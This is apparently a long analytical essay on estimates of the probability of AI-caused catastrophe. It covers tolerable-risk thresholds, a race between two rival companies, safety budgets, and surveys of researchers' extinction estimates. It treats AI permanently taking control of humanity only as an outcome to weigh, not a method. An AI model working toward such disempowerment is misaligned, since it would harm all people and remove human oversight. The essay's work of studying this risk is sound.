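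The Effective Altruism Forum poll also asked at what probability of doom it becomes unacceptable to develop artificial general intelligence. The median answer was 1 percent, but only five to seven people answered, one of whom said 80 percent, so the result does not show what the public would accept. One commenter rejected the question, arguing that even a 0.01 percent chance of extinction means almost a million deaths on average and that nobody may impose that on others. The poll's author replied that many people will also die without AI, and asked whether a vote at the United Nations would make the risk permissible. They disagree partly about who has the right to decide, which cannot be settled by choosing a probability threshold.

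We can compare these limits with Ruth's and Karl's credences if we assume that each credence covers the next 20 years and that the risk is the same every year. Ruth's annual risk is then about 0.26 percent and Karl's about 1.8 percent. The table shows these annual risks as multiples of each limit.

| Limit | Ruth (5 percent) | Karl (30 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year | 2.6 | 18 |
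| British limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year | 26 | 177 |
| NRC goal for accidents, about 1 in 2 million a year | 5,100 | 35,000 |
| Compton, 3 in a million in total | 17,000 | 100,000 |
| Stuart Russell, 1 in 100 million a year | 260,000 | 1.8 million |
| Aaronson, 2 percent in total | 2.5 | 15 |
| Median of the poll, 1 percent in total | 5 | 30 |

Both risks exceed every limit in the table, so both are intolerable by these standards. Only the economists' cutoffs, which can reach 33 percent or more when AI's benefits are large enough, could allow one and rule out the other. The yearly figures would be lower over a longer period, but Ruth's 5 percent would have to be spread over more than 500 years to meet the British limit for the public.

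AI companies and regulators have mostly avoided stating a probability. The safety frameworks of the leading developers generally set limits on what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities and leaves them to set their own criteria for what is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies first decide what level of risk is acceptable, then use it to work out which capabilities are too dangerous, and rely mainly on those capability limits because estimates of the risk itself are too unreliable.

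### The case for a fixed line

Expected utility theory rules out a fixed limit on risk because the break-even probability depends on what society stands to gain. That dependence also makes the break-even rule easy to abuse. Suppose the safe future is worth 80 and the good future 100, so the highest acceptable risk is 20 percent. A company that persuades a regulator that the good future is worth 200 raises the cutoff to 60 percent. Exaggerating the benefits would not raise a fixed limit.

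A limit on tolerable risk still leaves room to argue about the probability. Inspectors can easily check a limit on something they can measure, such as speed or radiation, but nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. Ruth and Karl could honestly assess the same system and reach 5 and 30 percent. This is a reason to set the limit on something testable, such as a capability.

A limit on tolerable risk can also help rivals hold back together. In a hypothetical example, two companies each decide whether to build a dangerous AI system. Each system built carries an independent risk of a catastrophe that would leave both companies with nothing. If both wait, the future is worth 80 to each. If only one builds and there is no catastrophe, it gets 110 and the other gets 60. If both build and there is no catastrophe, each gets 100.

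| Risk per system | Both wait | Build alone | Wait while the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 80 | 104.5 | 57 | 90.3 |
| 20 percent | 80 | 88 | 48 | 64 |
| 30 percent | 80 | 77 | 42 | 49 |

At 5 percent, each company does better by building, and both are better off than if they had waited. At 20 percent, each still does better by building whatever the other does, but they end up with 64 instead of the 80 they would have had by waiting, so a limit would help them only if someone enforced it. At 30 percent, each company prefers to wait if it expects the other to wait, and to build if it expects the other to build. A limit that both recognise could then be enough without enforcement, because it gives each a reason to expect the other to wait.

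Rivalry can therefore make the right policy at a 30 percent risk different from the right policy at 5 percent, even though both companies maximise expected utility. When the risk is 30 percent, any agreed limit below that works equally well, whether it is 1, 10, 15 or 25 percent. But a limit of 1 percent would also stop the companies when the risk is 5 percent, leaving each about 10 worse off. The best limit for both companies is about 10.6 percent, where both building is worth as much to them as both waiting. This is another break-even probability, and it would change if the payoffs changed. If the companies were likely to report only half of the true risk, the limit on reported risk should be half as high, at about 5.3 percent.

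## What it is worth to lower the risk, and when the starting level matters

A limit on tolerable risk settles whether society should go ahead with AI, but many people who worry about AI must instead decide how much to spend on making it safer. Some of them argue that Ruth and Karl have no reason to disagree about this. They say that nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers each seem to have less than a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation this century, so an AI risk above 1 percent is already the largest. Knowing where the risk lies between 1 and 99 percent would change little, because the same research is urgently needed whatever the figure.

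### Whether 1 percent is enough

Someone who prioritizes between causes replied to this argument that credible figures would be worth more to them than billions of dollars of risk reduction. One reason is that budgets depend on the figures. The largest risk also may not be the best one to spend money on. Suppose a billion dollars would remove either a thousandth of the AI risk or a hundredth of a pandemic risk of 1 percent. Spending it on pandemics would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Spending it on AI would lower the risk by 0.005 points on Ruth's credence of 5 percent and by 0.03 points on Karl's of 30 percent, so pandemics come first for Ruth and AI comes first for Karl.

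The starting level of risk can even determine whether a measure helps or harms. Suppose a government could get ahead of a hostile rival by shortening its safety tests. This would raise the risk of an accidental catastrophe by a tenth of its existing level, but lower the chance that the rival imposes a permanent tyranny, which would be as bad, by one percentage point. If Ruth's 5 percent and Karl's 30 percent are estimates of the accident risk, shortening the tests helps by Ruth's estimate, because it adds 0.5 points of risk and removes 1, but harms by Karl's, because it adds 3 and removes 1. The numbers are invented, but governments and companies considering a race do face this trade-off.

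How precise a risk estimate must be depends on the decision. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question on an online forum, asks whether people need to know only which side of a threshold the risk is on, its order of magnitude, or something more precise. It mentions that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5 percent to over 10 percent. The questioner couldn't tell whether this changed any of Carlsmith's recommendations.

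Under expected utility theory, lowering the risk from 10 to 1 percent is worth the same as lowering it from 99 to 90 percent, because both add nine points to the chance of survival. A defender of the 1 percent argument also claimed, wrongly, that both would make the future ten times as valuable in expectation. The first raises the chance of survival from 90 to 99 percent, an increase of a tenth, and only the second, which raises it from 1 to 10 percent, is a tenfold increase. The starting level matters only if it changes how many points a given effort removes, or if something else makes a point more valuable at one level than at another.

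### Costs that only survivors bear

Giving up money matters less to you if you may die before you can spend it. *Another Rationality Test* (Landsburg 2011) presents a puzzle based on ideas of the economist Richard Zeckhauser and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. You have no heirs you care about, so money is worthless to you after you die. If the revolver holds two bullets, how much would you pay to remove both? If it holds four, how much would you pay to remove one?

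Almost everybody would pay more to remove the two bullets, and Landsburg says he gave that answer himself. But there is a good argument that the two payments should be equal:

1. Removing both bullets eliminates a one-in-three chance of death. Removing the only bullet from a three-chamber revolver does the same, so it should be worth the same.
2. Now suppose there is an even chance that your captors will execute you before you can play with the three-chamber revolver. If they do, it makes no difference to you what you agreed to pay. If they don't, you are back in the previous situation. You should therefore agree to the same payment.
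3. With four bullets, of which you can remove one, the other three kill you half the time. The rest of the time you face three chambers and one bullet, exactly as in step 2.

If a payment raises the chance of survival from s to t, the largest share of a survivor's utility worth giving up is (t − s)/t. Removing both bullets when there are two raises the chance from 4/6 to 6/6, and removing one of four raises it from 2/6 to 3/6. The share is a third in both cases.

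Step 2 depends on the independence axiom, and Landsburg notes that the same principle underlies Allais's lottery. But rejecting the axiom doesn't automatically justify the popular answer. For example, someone with the risk function x² would give up five ninths of a survivor's utility in both cases.

The same formula shows what a five-point cut in the risk of catastrophe is worth.

| Change in the risk | Share of survivors' utility worth giving up |
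|---|---|
| 5 percent to zero | 5 percent |
| 30 to 25 percent | 6.7 percent |
| 50 to 45 percent | 9.1 percent |
| 95 to 90 percent | 50 percent |

Karl should be willing to sacrifice a third more than Ruth for the same five-percentage-point reduction in risk. This effect is modest at their credences and becomes large only when catastrophe is likely. It is also the opposite of the certainty effect, which leads people to value removing the last bit of risk most.

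All this assumes that only survivors bear the cost. One of Landsburg's readers calculated that removing the two bullets was worth twice as much as removing one of four. Landsburg corrected him because he had subtracted the payment whether or not the player lived. The reader's calculation would have been right for someone who wanted to leave the money to her children.

Measures against AI risk have costs of both kinds. If a safety rule permanently slows economic growth, most of its cost falls in a future that exists only if people survive. If society spends a tenth of its income on safety research this decade, people go without that income whether or not a catastrophe comes later. When the cost is of this second kind, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth the same to Ruth and Karl.

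### Effort that shifts the odds

The number of percentage points a measure removes usually matters more than the value of each point. A measure might remove a fixed share of the risk, which favours Karl six to one, remove a fixed number of points, or shift the odds.

The odds of catastrophe are its probability divided by the probability of avoiding it, p/(1 − p). Ruth's are 5 to 95 and Karl's are 30 to 70. If a measure multiplies the odds by k, where k is less than 1, the new probability is kp/(1 − p + kp). Subtracting this from p gives the reduction in risk:

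p(1 − p)(1 − k) / (1 − p(1 − k)).

For a small shift, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so the reduction is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.0475 for Ruth and 0.21 for Karl, so the measure removes about 4.4 times as many percentage points at Karl's level as at Ruth's. The next table shows the effect of a large shift that halves the odds.

| Baseline risk | Risk after halving the odds | Points removed |
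|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.6 percent | 2.4 |
| 30 percent | 17.6 percent | 12.4 |
| 50 percent | 33.3 percent | 16.7 |
| 95 percent | 90.5 percent | 4.5 |

Some people who discuss AI safety measure progress in "bits", where one bit is a halving of the odds. At Ruth's 5 percent, halving the odds is almost the same as halving the risk, which would leave 2.5 percent. At 95 percent, halving the odds would leave a risk of about 90 percent, while halving the risk would leave 47.5 percent.

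Effort might work like this if nobody knows how much safety work will be enough. An extra year of work prevents catastrophe only if the amount needed is slightly more than society would have done anyway. Someone who thinks the risk is very low expects the planned work to be enough, while someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain expects it to fall too far short for one more year to close the gap. An extra year is therefore most likely to be decisive when the risk is between these extremes. If uncertainty about the amount needed follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, each year of work multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the same factor.

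Nobody has measured how the risk of AI catastrophe responds to effort, so this remains a plausible assumption. It also leaves out the possibility that Ruth and Karl disagree about why catastrophe might happen, as well as how likely it is. If Karl's figure is high because he thinks the technical problem is close to unsolvable, he may expect a research programme to remove a twentieth of the risk where Ruth expects it to remove half. The programme would then take 1.5 points off his risk and 2.5 off hers, and Ruth should be willing to pay more for it. If his figure is high because he thinks companies are neglecting cheap precautions, he should expect effort to reduce the risk a great deal.

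### Other risks that humanity must also survive

Preventing an AI catastrophe does little good if something else ends humanity anyway. When several independent risks threaten extinction, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so lowering one risk is worth more when the others are low.

Suppose pandemics pose a separate 5 percent risk of extinction. Lowering the AI risk by one percentage point then raises the overall chance of survival by 0.95 points, whether the AI risk starts at 5 percent or 30. Lowering the pandemic risk by one point also adds 0.95 points if Ruth's 5 percent estimate of the AI risk is right, but only 0.70 if Karl's 30 percent is, because AI is then more likely to cause extinction anyway. Karl's higher estimate is therefore a reason for him to move money from pandemics to AI, but not a reason to value a one-point cut in the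 AI risk more than Ruth does.

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget among such risks. They define a risk's addressability as how much each dollar adds to the chance of surviving it. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to addressability. Spending raises that ratio, and once it reaches the next lowest, further money should go to both risks.

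When we have to survive more than one catastrophe, the better measure can be the one that removes fewer percentage points of risk. In one example, the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4 and 40 percent. Raising the first to 9 percent is better than raising the second to 80 percent, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6 percent (9 percent of 40 percent) rather than 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80 percent).

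The effect is smaller at Ruth's and Karl's levels. Suppose a budget could remove four percentage points of risk, divided in any way between the AI risk and the 5 percent pandemic risk. By the rule of Elga and colleagues, Ruth should split the money evenly and Karl should spend it all on AI. Karl's choice gives humanity a 70.3 percent chance of surviving both risks, compared with 69.3 percent if he spent everything on pandemics. Splitting the money makes almost no difference for Ruth, raising the chance from 94.05 percent to 94.09 percent compared with spending it all on one risk.

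Elga and colleagues tested whether people follow the rule by asking American volunteers to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk. In each of six problems, volunteers divided a hypothetical $100 million among three disasters to minimise the chance that any of them happened. The problems stated the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. In the first experiment, 783 people finished and passed an attention check.

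The volunteers spread the money too evenly. On a scale from 0 (everything on one risk) to about 1.10 (an equal split), their answers averaged 1.03, while the best answers averaged 0.83. They gave more to risks that responded well to spending, but they paid too little attention to the baseline chance of survival. In a simple model of their choices, the weight on that chance was 0.97, while a weight of 3.63 would have best matched the right answers. The weight on addressability was 2.39, much closer to the best match of 2.98.

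A second experiment tested whether a clearer presentation would help. One group of 797 people saw the problems described in terms of survival instead of disaster. Another 492 also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply the chance of surviving each risk, which spared them the hardest part of the calculation. Neither group did better, and the weight on survival fell, to 0.34 and 0.40. About 59 percent of those who saw the multipliers failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

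Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. They acknowledge that policymakers might do better than their volunteers, and that real spending has diminishing returns, which the problems they set left out. Some of those problems also involved chances of survival as low as a few percent, where ignoring the baseline is a serious mistake, but ignoring it matters less when the choice is between risks of 5 and 30 percent. The risks may also not be independent, since AI could help someone create a pandemic or help doctors stop one.

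### A danger that returns every century

Surviving AI this century is also worth less if similar dangers follow. The philosopher David Thorstad explores this in *High risk, low reward*, a paper Harris summarises. It starts from a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction.

Let each century be worth 1 if humanity survives it, and let r be the risk in each.

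1. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ. Adding these up for every n gives the expected value of the future, which is (1 − r)/r.
2. If humanity survives this century, it has gained 1 and has the same prospects as before, worth (1 − r)/r. Together these are worth 1/r.
3. A measure that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of getting there by fr. It is therefore worth fr × 1/r, which is f.

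The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1. Even eliminating it is worth only one century, because the risk returns in the next. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01/r centuries. In this model, that is 0.2 centuries at Ruth's level and 0.033 at Karl's, so the same reduction is worth six times as much to Ruth, who thinks the risk is lower.

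Survival is worth more to Ruth because she expects a longer future. If the risk is 5 percent in every century, humanity can expect another 19 centuries, compared with 2.3 if it is 30 percent. Thorstad concludes that the case for reducing existential risk is strongest when the risk is low. Harris adds an exception for permanent improvements. If society could lower the risk to 1 percent in every century, the gain would be 80 centuries on Ruth's credence and about 97 on Karl's, so the starting level would make little difference.

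The usual reply is that the danger may be concentrated in a short period, often called the "time of perils", after which humanity will be fairly safe. Suppose the risk falls to 0.1 percent a century after that period. The table shows what removing one percentage point of this century's risk would then be worth, calculated by the same method.

| How long the danger lasts | Ruth (5 percent a century) | Karl (30 percent a century) |
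|---|---|---|
| This century only | 10 centuries | 10 centuries |
| 3 centuries | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 centuries | 6.4 | 0.44 |
| Forever | 0.2 | 0.033 |

If the danger lasts only for this century, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth the same to Karl and Ruth, as in the simplest expected-utility calculation, and halving the risk is worth six times as much to Karl as to Ruth. If the danger lasts for ten centuries, a one-point cut is worth almost 15 times as much to Ruth as to Karl, because Karl thinks humanity has little chance of reaching the safe period.

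According to Harris, Thorstad considers three arguments for a time of perils and finds none of them convincing:

- Humanity's wisdom may catch up with its power, but nobody has made this argument precise.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is the best of the three, but doubts that enough spending would control the risks, or that societies would really behave this way.
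- People may settle other planets, but that would offer little protection against engineered diseases or a hostile AI.

A reader of the summary objected that most people who believe in a time of perils do so because of advanced AI, which the paper discusses only in a footnote. An AI that did what people wanted might protect them from every later danger. Another reader replied that this claim is unproven and would need its own paper.

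How far the model applies therefore depends on what Karl's 30 percent refers to. If it is the risk of a single transition to AI systems more capable than people, the first row applies, as long as the world that follows is safe. If he thinks every century will bring a technology as dangerous as AI, the last row is closer. But a 30 percent risk in every century would leave humanity only about a 3 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, and few people who estimate the risk from AI seem to mean that.

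### How much to spend

In his 2025 paper on how much to spend, Jones again values a life at about $10 million, as American regulators do. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual income per person in the United States. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk.

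How much society should spend also depends on how much the spending lowers the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of the next ten years, and no amount of spending can eliminate more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. People have a γ of 2, so each further cut in their consumption hurts more than the last, and they give no weight to future generations. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

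The table shows how this changes with the baseline risk. The middle-column figures for 0.5, 1 and 2 percent come from Jones's paper. The rest come from solving his equation with different inputs.

| Risk over the decade | Best spending, life valued at $10 million | Best spending, life valued at a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent of GDP | nothing |
| 1 percent | 15.8 percent | nothing |
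| 2 percent | 23.2 percent | nothing |
| 5 percent (Ruth) | 33 percent | 8 percent |
| 30 percent (Karl) | 50 percent | 27 percent |

With Jones's value of life, Karl should spend only about one and a half times as much as Ruth, although his risk is six times hers. Spending removes a share of the risk, so the first dollar would remove six times as many percentage points on Karl's estimate as on Ruth's. But the cheapest reductions come first, and a society that has already given up a third of its income finds it painful to give up more. People also pay before they know whether catastrophe will come, so Karl's higher risk does not lower the expected cost of paying, as it would in Russian roulette.

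The results support part of the 1 percent argument. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that even a 1 percent risk justifies economically large measures, so nobody has to believe in a 90 percent risk before wanting to act. His minimum of 1 percent of GDP comes to more than $310 billion a year for the United States. But the size of the budget depends on the risk. Jones ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. When the risk was equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 2 percent, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in a third of the simulations. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent, and the best level was zero in only about an eighth of the simulations.

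Spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. In the main case, the equation gives a cutoff of about 0.24 percent risk, far below either Ruth's credence or Karl's. They would disagree about whether to spend anything only if a full year's GDP eliminated between about 0.5 and 3.2 percent of the avoidable risk, and Jones assumes it eliminates 50 percent. Growiec and Prettner reach a more extreme result because they leave out how much spending reduces the risk. They ask what share of consumption people should give up forever if that would make AI certain to be safe, and find that it is almost all of it when γ is above 1.

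Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly, but doubts that it values avoiding extinction as highly as Jones assumes. She looks at US spending on asteroid defence, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid. She estimates that about $3 billion has halved the risk, lowering an American's chance of being killed by an asteroid over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That comes to around $750,000 for each life the programme can be expected to save, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for the value of a life ten years from now.

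The last column of the table uses Chevalier's lower figure. This raises the cutoff for spending anything to about 2.4 percent, so a 1 percent risk no longer justifies any spending. Ruth and Karl are both still above the cutoff, but Karl should now spend more than three times as much as Ruth.

It isn't clear that the lower figure is the right one. Chevalier says people may really think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, but they may also find it hard to judge small probabilities. In a survey she cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Countries can also leave the expense to others, and spending that is low for that reason doesn't measure how much people value survival. By her estimate, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and most other countries spend very little.

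Other uses of the money matter too. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that some charities save lives in poor countries for around $5,000 each, a two-thousandth of Jones's figure. At that rate, $100 billion would save 20 million people, if charities could find enough lives to save so cheaply. The same money spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point to save as many of the eight billion people now alive, in expectation. That is a twentieth of Ruth's risk but less than a hundredth of Karl's, so spending that removed the same fraction of either risk could save more lives than the charities on his credence but not on hers. Another commenter feared that a sudden $100 billion a year might increase the risk, since people in the field already accuse each other of making things worse. Jones's equation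 excludes that possibility because it assumes that more spending always lowers the risk.

The economist Danial Lashkari raises a different difficulty in his slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Jones treats the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on safety alongside it, but most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, saying that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically, which he thinks won't happen because AI is worth too much. If he is right about the method, the main loss from pursuing safety is the benefits of AI that people would have to delay or give up. Jones's budget figures leave out that loss, which Ruth and Karl would have to compare with the risk that slowing down removes.

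## Uncertain and disputed estimates

How much to spend on safety depends on the size of the risk, and nobody knows whether Ruth's or Karl's estimate is more accurate. Both estimates are common among AI researchers. The median answer in a large 2023 survey was 5 percent, and in the next round about a quarter of the researchers answered 25 percent or more.

### What researchers say when asked

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. In its general question, it asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest round, which ran in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that 2,052 people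 replied, about one in ten, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

| Answers to the general question | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Mean | 16.2 percent | 18.3 percent |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers in 2023 ran from 0 to 70 percent. Hanania gives the quartiles for the later round as 1 and 25 percent in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

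The choice between median and mean can change a policy decision. If a measure is worth taking only when the risk is above 10 percent, the 2023 median supports rejecting it and the 2023 mean supports taking it. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right figure should use the mean, because it equals her own probability of catastrophe.

The people who answered may not be typical of the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the 40 percent who gave a risk of at least 10 percent would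 represent only about 20 percent of the field. In the December 2024 round, 51 percent gave at least 10 percent, and the same assumption would lower that to about 26 percent. The bias may also run the other way, because AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

Wording seems to matter less, at least within this survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent is randomly assigned one of three versions of the question, one of which asks only about the next hundred years. In 2023 the median answer to each version was either 5 or 10 percent.

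Estimates differ far more between groups that the Forecasting Research Institute has studied. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group, all specialists, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a good record on other questions, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group changed its estimate much after long discussion.

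Individuals' estimates have drawn a lot of attention since September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned about extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports the reply of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives Hubinger's estimate and two higher ones, from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* includes Neel Nanda's.

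| Person | Probability of extinction | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10 percent | ten years | none stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10 percent "not unreasonable" | ten years | none stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10 percent | none stated | none stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | about 50 percent | none stated | none stated |
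| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70 percent | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

These numbers can't simply be ranked, because they cover different periods. Williams's 70 percent is seven times Hubinger's 10 percent, but about 23 times as high per year if each risk is spread evenly over its period. Williams's figure also applies only if nothing is done, so he might give a much lower figure for what he expects to happen.

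### What the number refers to

"P(doom)" usually means the probability of human extinction this century. Growiec and Prettner, whose welfare calculations put the acceptable risk very low, distinguish this from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction once transformative AI has arrived. Suppose Karl's 30 percent is of the second kind. Ruth may agree with him about how dangerous the technology is but think there is only a one-in-six chance that it will arrive this century, which gives her an overall risk of 5 percent. Someone deciding whether to switch on a transformative AI should use the 30 percent, and someone comparing AI with pandemics over the century should use the 5 percent.

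The severity of the event being forecast matters as much as the condition. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of humanity but leaves room for recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its potential. Permanent disempowerment counts as existential on their definition even if everyone survives. The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about mass deaths and extinction in its 2022 tournament, which is discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The superforecasters' median probability was about 2 percent that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 0.38 percent that it would cause extinction. The specialists' medians were 12 and 3 percent. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also uses deaths of more than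 a tenth of humanity as its threshold.

Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 risks a probability above 10 percent. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* compares this result with Hinton's 10 percent estimate for the death of everyone and treats it as a less alarming estimate of the same danger, although a million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of the world's population.

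Whether disempowerment belongs in the total depends on how bad it would be. Suppose Karl's 30 percent combines a 10 percent risk of extinction with a 20 percent risk that AI permanently takes control but people live on in some comfort. If a good future is worth 100, disempowerment 40 and extinction 0, his expected loss is 10 + 0.2 × 60, or 22, instead of 30. If Ruth's 5 percent is all extinction, his risk is 4.4 times as bad as hers. The single figure of 30 percent gives the right answer only if permanent disempowerment is as bad as extinction.

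A panel's answer to one question can also be mistaken for an answer to another. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the institute asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress had come closest to the truth. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as if it were the probability of the scenario, then later corrected the error.

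Assumptions about policy may be the largest source of confusion. The experts in the survey of 24 risks put only five above 10 percent when they assumed practical safety measures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard, using an adapted version of AI Impacts' question that added the word "unimpeded" to describe AI's development. The mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among researchers in 2023. Much of that difference surely comes from who attends such an event, so it doesn't measure the effect of the added word.

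A good argument in the comments under Hanania's article is that some optimistic forecasters must be assuming governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI, so it would be a mistake to cite their optimism as a reason not to do so. Suppose Ruth thinks the risk is 30 percent without regulation and 2 percent with it, and is about 90 percent sure that governments will regulate. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8 percent. A politician who read that as a small risk and dropped the regulation would raise the risk to 30 percent by her estimate. The value of regulation depends on the 28-point gap between her two conditional estimates, which can't be worked out from her overall estimate alone.

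### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on these estimates at all.

1. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's opinion isn't enough.
2. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. There is no comparable record of AI causing extinction, or of anything similar enough to use instead.
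3. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid using well-tested physics. Nobody has such a theory of how AI might cause extinction.
4. That leaves subjective judgement. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can judge rare or unprecedented events.

The last step is hard to answer, because even the outcome would hardly show who had been right. Ruth gave humanity a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and Karl gave it 70 percent. If an observer began equally torn between them and no catastrophe occurred, the observer should be only about 58 percent confident that Ruth's figure was the better one. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for Karl's figure, but quite possibly nobody would be left to learn from it.

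Some experts share these doubts. Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, though he called 10 percent reasonable. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, others thought it was low, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it.

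Agreement between AI systems doesn't make the estimates more reliable either. Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo published human estimates in the training data. Counting them as 241 further opinions would make the evidence look much firmer than it is.

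The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government has to act on some view of the risk even if it refuses to state one. If a safe future is worth 80 and a good future with AI 100, a government that goes ahead is acting as though the risk were below 20 percent. Leaving the number out makes its judgement harder for citizens to examine without making it more reliable, which is a particular problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's first step.

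Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The first condition is sensible. A measure that costs 1 and halves the risk is worth taking if the risk is above 2 percent, so Ruth and Karl can both support it without settling their dispute. But the measure might do no good if the risk were negligible, in which case the second condition would rule it out. Rejecting it for that reason would mean treating a disputed risk as zero, which needs as much justification as treating it as 30 percent.

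Their argument is stronger against policies that need a precise figure. An approximate estimate is enough when the cutoff is 2 percent, but it is a poor basis for a rule under which 19 percent is acceptable and 21 percent isn't.

### Averaging, and when to apply a threshold

Suppose Nora thinks Ruth's estimate of 5 percent and Karl's of 30 percent are equally likely to be right. Her probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 30, or 17.5 percent. Under expected utility theory, going ahead is worth 95 if Ruth is right and 70 if Karl is, which averages 82.5. It would be worth the same to someone sure that the risk was 17.5 percent. If the safe future is worth 80, both Nora and that person should go ahead. Buchak's theory also uses only her average probability if Nora considers final outcomes, as the theory requires. With the risk function x², a 17.5 percent risk has a weight of about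 0.32, whether Nora is sure of that figure or reached it by averaging.

The spread does matter if Nora can find out more before she decides. If a study could show who is right, she would go ahead if Ruth's figure was right and get 95, or refuse if Karl's was right and get 80. That averages 87.5, so the study is worth up to 5 to her. It would be worth nothing to someone certain that the risk is 17.5 percent.

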